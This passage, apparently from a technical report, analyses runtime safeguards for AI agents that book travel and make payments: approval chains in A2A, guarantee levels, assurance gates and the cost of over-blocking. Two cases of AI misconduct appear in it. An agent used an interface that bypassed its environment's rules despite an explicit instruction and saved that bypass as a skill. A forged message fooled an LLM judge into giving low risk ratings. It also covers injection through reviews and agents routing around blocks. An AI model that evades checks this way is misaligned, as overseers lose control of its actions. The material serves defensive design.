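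They tested a prototype with 32 kinds of fault in four areas of work, including payments and email, with 20 variants of each combination. None of the 2,560 attacks caused a harmful effect. The best incomplete arrangement, which combined a policy check with a permit for the exact final action, let 65.6 percent through because it did not check what happened between the two. The full system also completed all 700 harmless tasks. It did not carry out any of the 200 unclear tasks, and marked each as needing further evidence or approval.

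Zheng and Yang then removed one check at a time. Without the check on where values came from, attacks succeeded in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and area. No attacks succeeded without the rule that authority must not grow, because other checks caught the same faults. Removing a separate limit on delegation let 4 through. These counts depend on which faults the test contains, but they are consistent with the idea that narrow authority does not replace information about where values came from. The checks take little time, with a median of about 7 milliseconds per action, and the record for 20 steps takes up about 49 kilobytes.

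Zheng and Yang's test had 0 failures in 2,560 trials. They reject the usual statistical inference that the failure rate is below about 0.12 percent, because they designed the faults themselves and the variants are not independent samples. The test also didn't involve a language model. It usefully shows that the program enforces its own rules, but it provides little evidence about attacks outside the list.

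The record shows that nobody altered the invoice amount, but the invoice may still be false. If an attacker obtains the key that signs root grants, the protection fails. The limits in a grant apply to one action at a time, so enforcing the 600-euro limit for the whole trip would also require a running total. The operator must define in advance which component performs each step and under which contract, so a travel agent that the assistant finds during the job would not be covered. Zheng and Yang have not connected the prototype to A2A or MCP.

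### Pausing for authorisation in A2A

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents pass a request for authority back up the chain. Suppose the payment service needs the employee's approval for 340 euros. It moves its task to the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains in a message what it needs. The travel agent can answer, refuse, negotiate or contact somebody who can decide. It can also put its own task into the same state, which passes the request to the assistant. If the assistant does the same, the request reaches the employee, and all three tasks wait for a response.

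The approval is often a credential, such as an access token. It should go straight to the agent that asked for it, because every agent along the way can read a credential sent back through the chain. If it has to travel that way, the specification recommends encrypting it and tying it to the agent that asked. Earlier versions relied more on messages to carry credentials. In version 0.2.1, according to A2A Protocol, the client obtained the new credentials and supplied them with its next message. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, for version 0.3.0, still looks for the token inside the message.

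With direct delivery, however, the payment service may resume work as soon as it has the credential, and the agents in between may not detect this unless they have subscribed to updates.

A2A standardises how an agent asks for approval but, according to a working draft quoted by AGNTCY, does not define what an approval covers, how long it is valid or how anyone revokes it. Ghumare notes that the paused state does not grant permission by itself, and that an agent must not assume one approval covers later messages on the same task. These precautions are sensible, but each company must still settle the undefined points itself. If the employee approves "the hotel, 340 euros", the payment service and the travel agent may differ on whether the approval covers a second attempt after a failed payment.

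AGNTCY also points out that an A2A request has no field naming the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text, and a gate between two agents has nothing definite to check. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the intended actions and resources. The assistant could declare "book, train and hotel", and the travel agent would refuse anything else. The declaration may only restrict what the caller could already do, since otherwise an agent could grant itself authority by declaring it. Nobody has registered such an extension yet. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) describes another extension, which lets an agent request a verifiable credential during a task, such as a certification from an independent party.

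The employee is well placed to decide, because the request shows both the original goal and the specific payment. However, the explanation has passed through the travel agent, which could have reworded it. The approval also cannot enforce the goal, because software can check an amount, a payee and a task number against the approval, but not whether a hotel is suitable for the visit.

### Delegates that the caller cannot see

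The chain of paused tasks appears only when an agent lacks authority. If the travel agent has its own account with the payment service, nothing pauses and the employee never learns that the service exists.

This follows from A2A's principle of opaque execution, under which agents cooperate based on what they declare and exchange, without revealing their plans or tools. A task that one program completes therefore looks the same from outside as one that passes through four companies. This opacity helps operators protect their methods and suppliers, and it keeps callers from depending on details that may change. But the assistant's host cannot calculate even the simple lower bound for the chain without knowing how many agents are in it.

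ConSerts also hide a good deal. The baler's software does not need to know which company made the tractor's speed sensor. It needs a guarantee from the tractor, and the tractor may give that guarantee only while the sensor works. In the same way, the assistant could do without the name of the payment service if the travel agent's guarantee had the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ AND x₂,

where x₁ means that the payment service currently guarantees the total limit and x₂ that the travel agent runs the version an assessor examined. Opaque execution is compatible with this. The difficulty is that every link has to report upwards, and in a ConSert a missing report counts as 0. A2A tasks report progress and results, but the protocol has no standard message for a guarantee that has just lapsed. An extension could add one. Even then, if each of three links repeated its evaluation every ten seconds, up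 to 30 seconds could pass before a change at the far end reached the assistant, which is long enough for several payments.

### Disclosure, depth limits and a check at the last step

One remedy is to make agents disclose their delegates. The assistant could then count them, require a certificate from each, and notice when two apparently separate travel agents use the same payment service. AGNTCY sketches an access token that lists, in nested order, each agent that has acted for the user, though its identity service does not issue such tokens yet. A payment service could refuse tokens without a complete list. But the list would contain only agents that used the token, so if the travel agent gave the hotel search to another company under a separate login, that company would be missing. Operators may also be unwilling to reveal their suppliers to every client, but they could disclose them to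 an assessor instead.

A depth limit is less intrusive. The employee's grant could permit two further steps, and each agent would reduce the number by one before passing the grant on. This prevents endless chains, but it keeps the number of agents small only if each delegates to few others. If the travel agent hands work to three others and each of those to three more, the job involves 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents. At 99 percent each, the lower bound is 87 percent. A limit on the total number of agents would be more useful, but somebody would have to keep count across companies. An agent can evade either limit by starting a new task in its own name.

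A check at the final action avoids these problems because it does not depend on what happened earlier in the chain. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an agent why an online checkout is slow, and that agent brings in a specialist agent, which proposes restarting the payment software. The engineer approves the restart, and the server that performs it checks the approval and its own rules before acting. The number of agents in between and their error rates do not matter, as long as the restart cannot happen any other way.

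For the supplier visit, the company could give the travel agent a virtual payment card with a 600-euro limit. The bank would refuse anything above the limit, regardless of which programs were involved or what they had read. This is probably the strongest guarantee available for the trip, and it requires no certificate from the travel agent. It does not ensure that the travel agent books the right hotel. If the travel agent pays from its own account and invoices the company later, the bank's check comes too late to stop the booking, and the company has to rely on its contract with the operator.

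Confidential data is harder to protect in this way because there is no single last step to check. Once the assistant has sent the employee's passport number to the travel agent, any program further along the chain can copy it, and the company controls only the check before the first message.

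## What an agent may still do when conditions fail

A refused payment leaves the trip half arranged. The assistant may still be able to compare trains, finish a draft or cancel a hotel room safely, but the host can permit these actions only if somebody worked out in advance which actions remain acceptable after which failures.

### Degradation, refusal, retry and shutdown

Graceful degradation is a planned switch to a smaller set of permitted actions when the conditions for the larger set no longer hold. When a speed sensor fails, the baler drops to a lower guarantee level, at which the farmer steers and the baler keeps pressing hay. The office assistant could lose its permission to pay but still compare trains and give the employee a finished itinerary to book by hand.

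A refusal blocks one action and leaves every other permission in place. A retry repeats a failed step with the same permissions, which makes sense if the calendar server was briefly unreachable. A shutdown withdraws all permissions. Degradation is for failures that cast doubt on many actions but not all, such as the expiry of the travel agent's certificate.

Refusing actions one at a time is a risky way to handle such a failure, because an agent may find another route when one is blocked, as in Ray's experiments. If the host instead withdraws permission for all outgoing messages at once, the model cannot get around a blocked email by passing the same text to the travel agent.

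### An illustrative certificate

The certificate below is invented, and no assessor has examined whether its conditions are sufficient. It applies the logic of a ConSert to the office assistant's host and uses five inputs:

- x₁: The host, its language models and its rules are the tested versions, and connected programs can reach the company's data and money only through the host.
- x₂: An assessor has examined the running version of every connected server and agent.
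- x₃: The planning model has read no text from outside the company, apart from approved tool descriptions. The host keeps invitations and suppliers' replies in variables, as FIDES does.
- x₄: The host knows the result of every booking and payment so far.
- x₅: Somebody with the authority to approve actions can answer before the deadline.

| Guarantee level | Condition | Permitted operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
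| 1: act freely within limits | x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄ | Email the supplier, give tasks to the travel agent and pay, without asking |
| 2: act with approval | x₁ AND x₄ AND x₅ | The same, but a person approves the exact content, recipient and price of each action |
| 3: read and draft only | x₁ | Read the company's own data, including card statements, and write drafts that stay inside the company |
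| 4: stop (default) | None | No tool calls |

At levels 1 and 2, all payments go through a virtual card with a 600-euro limit. As in any ConSert, the host uses the best level whose condition is true, and a missing result counts as false.

Level 2 omits x₂ and x₃ because a person looks at each action before it takes effect. This protects less than it may seem to, since the employee can check an email for confidential content but cannot see whether an instruction hidden in a review led the model to choose a hotel. Level 3 omits x₄ because reading a card statement cannot cause a second payment. It also excludes searches on outside websites, since a search can send data out.

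If x₁ is 0, the host is suspect, and nobody can rely on it to enforce its own restrictions. The default guarantee must hold anyway, so the company's login system has to cancel the host's access tokens and the bank has to freeze the card.

### Three compositions

In the first composition, the assistant uses the company's assessed calendar and email servers and a travel agent whose attestation matches an assessed version. The employee is in a meeting and cannot approve anything. Level 1 does not need x₅, so the assistant can arrange the whole trip.

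In the second case, the assistant has found its travel agent on an open network, and the agent has no certificate. The employee is at their desk, so the host drops to level 2 and asks them before it hands over the task and the card number. If the travel agent misuses the card, the company can lose at most 600 euros, but the card does not protect the employee's passport number.

The third composition changes during the job. The assistant has booked a hotel but no train when the employee connects a hotel-review server that nobody has assessed. This sets x₂ to 0, and the host drops to level 2. Suppose the host also puts the server's unlabeled results directly into the planning model's context, so x₃ becomes 0 as well. When the employee then goes into a meeting, the host drops to level 3, at which the assistant can draft the train booking but not send it. After the meeting, the employee removes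 the server.

| Situation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessed travel agent, employee in a meeting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Travel agent without a certificate, employee available | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New server joins, employee in a meeting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Server removed, employee available | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A new connection affects x₂ and x₃ because they refer to the whole session rather than to a list of the original servers. The disadvantage is that connecting an unassessed tool for converting miles to kilometres also ends level 1.

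### No natural standstill

Once the assistant has started booking, it has no state in which it can safely wait indefinitely, as a tractor usually can by standing still in a field. Suppose the hotel room costs 210 euros, with free cancellation until Thursday at 18:00, and the train ticket costs 140 euros and is non-refundable. Stopping before either booking costs nothing. Stopping after booking only the hotel costs nothing until the cancellation deadline and 210 euros after it. Stopping after booking only the train wastes 140 euros unless somebody completes the trip.

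The assistant should therefore make reversible bookings first, so that it can degrade more safely if a condition fails. The host should recheck all the conditions immediately before the first irreversible step.

The certificate as written has a gap here, because level 3 forbids outgoing actions, including cancelling the room. Allowing all cancellations at level 3 would let an injected instruction cancel other people's bookings. A better solution, based on the Simplex pattern, is to have ordinary software store the exact cancellation call when the assistant books the room. If the host is at level 3 or 4 on Thursday at 17:00 and nobody has confirmed the trip, that software makes the call without using the model. The software has to run outside the host, because at level 4 the host has lost its access.

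Even this simple rule can be wrong. If the employee has bought a train ticket by phone in the meantime, they will arrive in a city where they no longer have a room. Somebody has to decide in advance which mistake is less harmful, and the answer may be different when there is a trade fair in town.

Other effects have no cancellation call. The supplier has already received the email proposing Tuesday, and anyone who wants to correct it can only send another. A payment may also be in progress when a condition fails. The host cannot recall it, so if no confirmation arrives, x₄ becomes 0 and the assistant may only read the card statement until it shows whether the payment went through. The host therefore has to keep track of actions already started, even after a change of level restricts what the assistant may do next.

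### Text that the model has already read

When the employee removed the review server, x₂ returned to 1 but x₃ did not, because the reviews were still in the planning model's context and could influence every later step. By contrast, once the tractor's speed sensor is repaired, its past readings soon cease to matter. The assistant can return to level 1 only through a new session that starts from the employee's original request and the host's record of bookings. The new session repeats some work and must not receive a summary written by the old one.

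Saved notes can undo the effect of a fresh start. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes an incident with an open-source agent framework that kept model-written skills between tasks. An agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. It then saved the bypass as a reusable skill, which later rounds of refinement made more effective. An assistant that resets its context but keeps such skills has not returned to its tested state, so x₁ should be 0 as well.

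The same applies to data the system has already disclosed. Dropping to level 3 stops further disclosure, but the travel agent keeps the passport number it received at level 1.

### Human reviewers as a condition

Level 2 depends on people, who are often the scarcest resource. In the example, each employee approves their own trip. Suppose instead that a travel desk of two people approves trips for the whole company, and each can decide one request a minute. If the email server installs an unassessed update, all the assistants that use it drop to level 2 at the same time. If 300 of them need a decision, the last one waits two and a half hours. If travel companies hold their prices for 20 minutes, the desk can deal with 40 requests in time, and the other 260 offers lapse.

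So x₅ must mean that a suitable reviewer can respond in time, not just that somebody is on duty. Zabolotnii requires a reviewer with the right role whose workload, queue and response time fit the deadline. If there is none, the system must defer the action or stop, and it may never treat silence as approval. The hosts also have to reserve places in the queue. Otherwise all 300 could see at the same moment that the desk is free and set x₅ to 1.

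Adding reviewers is expensive, and hurrying them undermines the review. A certificate could limit how many requests each reviewer handles per hour, but engineers would need evidence for that limit, as they do for a braking distance.

### Runtime Assurance Contracts

The illustrative certificate sets a level for the whole session. Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract, proposed in 2026 for medical, industrial and legal uses among others, instead determines what the agent may do next before each consequential action. The options include acting, verifying something, retrying, switching to another component, asking a human, deferring and stopping.

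Mandatory gates control the decision to act. Each gate yields 1 (passed), 0 (failed) or "unknown", and the agent may act only if

g₁ = 1 AND g₂ = 1 AND … AND gₙ = 1.

An unknown result blocks the action, just as a failure does. Risk scores and a model's confidence can influence which component gets the task. Low confidence can also reduce the agent's authority, but high confidence never makes up for a gate that has not passed. The table applies the six basic gates to the supplier visit.

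| What the gate checks | Example | Possible next steps if it does not pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy allows the action, or a reviewer has approved it | The payment is within the budget | Ask a human, defer or stop |
| The context is fresh and traceable | The hotel's price is from today | Refresh it and retry |
| The record of the action is complete | The host knows where the account number came from | Verify it, or ask a human if the consequences are serious |
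| The component may do this task | The travel agent runs an assessed version | Switch to another component or stop |
| A suitable reviewer can answer in time | The travel desk has a free place | Defer or stop |
| No earlier failure remains open | No payment has an unknown result | Retry, ask a human or stop |

This makes the response more specific than dropping to the next level. If a price is stale, the agent only needs to query it again, and the employee doesn't need to be told. Each retry or switch uses part of a fixed budget, and once that runs out, the agent can only ask a human, defer or stop. For the last gate in the table, though, engineers would have to rule out retrying payments, because a retry could make the same payment twice.

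The contract also ties each approval to the versions of the context, rules, component, input and output that the reviewer saw. If the employee approves a hotel at 210 euros and the travel agent then returns a price of 230, the approval is void. It stays valid after the employee goes home, as long as nothing else has changed. This would settle what an approval covers, which is one of the points A2A leaves to each company. Code-hosting platforms have a similar option that dismisses an approval when somebody changes the code after the review.

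### Gates against scores

A common alternative to mandatory gates is a weighted score. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are risk signals and w₁, w₂ and w₃ their weights, the system acts only if

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ < τ,

where τ is the threshold. An introductory example from a vendor of evaluation software uses a threshold of 0.6. A message that is 85 percent likely to be asking for somebody's password, and otherwise looks harmless, then scores about 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38 and gets through. The low values of the other two signals have compensated for the high one.

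Zabolotnii compared the two rules on file changes proposed by a coding agent. Of 174 constructed cases, 87 contained a fault, such as a path leading out of the permitted folder, an encoded password or a silently disabled test. The other 87 were similar but harmless. The system had to block 63 of the faulty changes and send the remaining 24 to a human. A further baseline checked only whether the declared file path and the form of the change were permitted.

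| Rule | Admitted, of 63 to block | Admitted, of 24 to review | Refused, of 87 harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory gates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with the vendor's weights | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Check of the declared path and form | 38 | 24 | 0 |

With the vendor's weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, no single signal reaches 0.6. The score caught 7 faulty changes, all of a type that can trigger two detectors at once (0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70).

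The zeros for the gates overstate their performance, because Zabolotnii improved the detectors after the first run and then tested them again on the same cases. In the first run, the gates admitted 7 of the 24 changes that needed a review. An earlier version of the study reported 280 cases, but most of them turned out to be near copies of each other.

The tuned score made the same decision as the gates in every case, including the two false refusals, and a short proposition explains why. Suppose the signals are all 0 or 1, the weights are positive, and each signal is sometimes the only one to fire. The score and the gates then agree on every case if and only if

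0 < τ ≤ the smallest weight.

If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any signal that fires is enough to refuse the action, which is the rule the gates apply. If the threshold is higher than some weight, a case that triggers only that signal gets through. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, and 30 matched the gates in every case. A score can therefore be as strict as the gates, but only with settings that remove compensation between signals, which is the reason people use a score.

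The proposition does not cover graded signals, which have a further weakness if they come from a judge. In a research deployment that Zabolotnii cites, a language model rated each tool call, and calls rated 3 out of 10 or higher waited for a human. A forged user message lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3. If such a rating decided between levels 1 and 2, the attacker could choose the level.

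### Faults that no gate detects

The more informative test used 124 new cases written by an OpenAI model that was given the policy and a description of the gates, but not the gates themselves. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 faulty changes and refused 1 of the 45 harmless ones. The tuned score admitted the same 35, and the score with the vendor's weights admitted 78.

Only some of the 35 are failures of the gates. Two came from an error in the test setup. Eleven contained well-known placeholder passwords, which the detector ignores on purpose, and six weakened a test in a way that a different check is supposed to catch. Excluding the placeholder passwords and weakened tests, the gates missed 16 of 62 faults that their own detectors should have found, or 26 percent, with a plausible range of 17 to 38 percent. The 16 included passwords spread over several lines, and settings that switch off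 whole groups of tests.

The choice between gates and scores therefore matters less than the quality of the detectors. A fault that no detector picks up passes every gate and changes no score. In the supplier visit, an unrecorded cancellation fee would leave all the inputs at 1 and the host at level 1.

Two smaller tests cover the parts of the contract that depend on earlier events. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of events, each with the correct decision at the end. The full contract got all 18 right. A version that looked only at the current state of the gates got 12, one that accepted old approvals after a change got 13, and one that assumed a reviewer is always available got 16. The sequences illustrate which mistakes each omission causes, but they do not measure reliability, because the same person wrote both the contract and the correct answers.

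The other test had 24 invented episodes about merging code, with 72 attempted actions. Two sessions of the model GPT-6 Sol labelled every attempt without seeing the programs' decisions, and they agreed on all 72. The contract matched all the labels, and so did a separately written program with the same policy and memory of versions, approvals and deadlines. So there is no evidence that this contract is better than another careful implementation. Keeping track of versions and reviewers seems to be what helps. None of the 72 attempts ended in a deferral, so these episodes did not test what happens when no reviewer is available.

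### The harm of blocking too much

The gates refused 2 of the harmless changes, or 2.3 percent, but the cases are constructed, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. If a task had 50 steps and each had an independent 2.3 percent chance of a false refusal, about 69 percent of tasks would have at least one. The fallback matters because a system that shut down at each failed gate would finish fewer than a third of these tasks. If it asked the employee a question instead, most of the tasks would need one or two answers.

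Blocking can also do direct harm. Zabolotnii mentions delayed medical care, denied services, downtime and unequal access to the few available reviewers. In one of the paper's examples, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The system refreshes the list and then asks a clinician. If no clinician is free, it may hold the order. The delay is harmless for a vitamin but dangerous for an urgent antibiotic, so "defer" is a safe state only for some orders, and a general rule cannot identify them.

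As a rough estimate for the supplier visit, suppose an unnecessary block wastes half an hour of the employee's time, worth 30 euros, and the worst loss on the virtual card is 600 euros. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is above 30/600 = 5 percent. The damage from a leaked passport number has no such limit, so stricter gates make sense there. Engineers should do this calculation when they decide which gates are mandatory, because if the host did it for each action, the gates would turn back into a score.

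Strict conditions also give attackers a new target. An attacker who takes the assessor's server offline sets x₂ to 0 for every assistant that relies on it. The attack doesn't lose anyone money directly, but it leaves the travel desk with 300 requests to handle, which makes the desk more likely to approve a dishonest one. To prevent this, the host could accept an assessor's last answer for a few hours, but it would be relying on an outdated certificate for that long.

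Counting unknown results as failures seems right for levels 1 and 2, where a mistake may be irreversible. The case for stopping the agent altogether is much weaker, because reading and drafting are still somewhat useful to the employee and carry little risk if the host works.

### Reduced permissions in current products

Current agent software has several of the necessary parts, but they rarely form ranked levels with tested conditions. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source system for running agents on a user's own computer. The model proposes actions, and the surrounding software authorises them according to a permission mode and asks the user to confirm risky ones. For actions that delete, overwrite, send or publish something, the system is designed to ask for confirmation, allow cancellation where the tool supports it, and block the action if a check fails. Jin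 and colleagues do not claim formal safety guarantees.

Permission modes resemble guarantee levels, since each one defines what the agent may do. But a user who picks a mode at the start of a session bases the choice on how much they trust the agent in general. Permission modes provide graceful degradation only if software switches to a more restrictive one when a particular condition fails, for example because an unassessed server has joined.

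Other products mostly respond to single events. Claude Code's judge blocks individual tool calls, and VS Code can refuse to run a server that isn't in the company's registry. Many hosts would need further work to offer level 2, since most of those Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step in their default setup.

Fable 5.1's fallback to an older model is closer to degradation, because the user still gets an answer. But attacks succeeded through this fallback. Engineers have to assess a fallback at least as carefully as the normal mode, because the system uses it when something already looks wrong.

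### A rule that the model should fail

All these measures restrict the agent from outside. In September 2026, Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* proposed rules for the model itself. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), the draft requires a model to fail its task if it could succeed only by meaningfully violating the code. It also requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition, after which the model may not continue or restart without new authorisation. Tool outputs, web content and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default under the draft. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown and from hiding their reasoning.

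The rule addresses the agent's tendency to look for a way around a block. If the host forbids a payment, a model that follows the rule reports that it could not book the hotel, rather than asking the travel agent to pay and send an invoice later. This would make degradation more dependable, particularly where the host cannot see every way around the block. However, users have to expect that some jobs will be left unfinished. Hennis warns that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed, and that the people who run the service desk should know this beforehand.

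The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft does not yet use the draft in training and plans to revise it towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. Hennis adds that Microsoft presents the draft as a goal and does not guarantee how current models perform.

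Even a model trained on the final version would only tend to report failure rather than try another route, and no runtime check can confirm such a tendency exactly. An assessor could gather evidence for it by withdrawing permissions in the middle of test tasks and counting how often the model does each. Until the model fails these tests rarely enough for the guarantee in question, the host's own block has to be sufficient without the model's cooperation.
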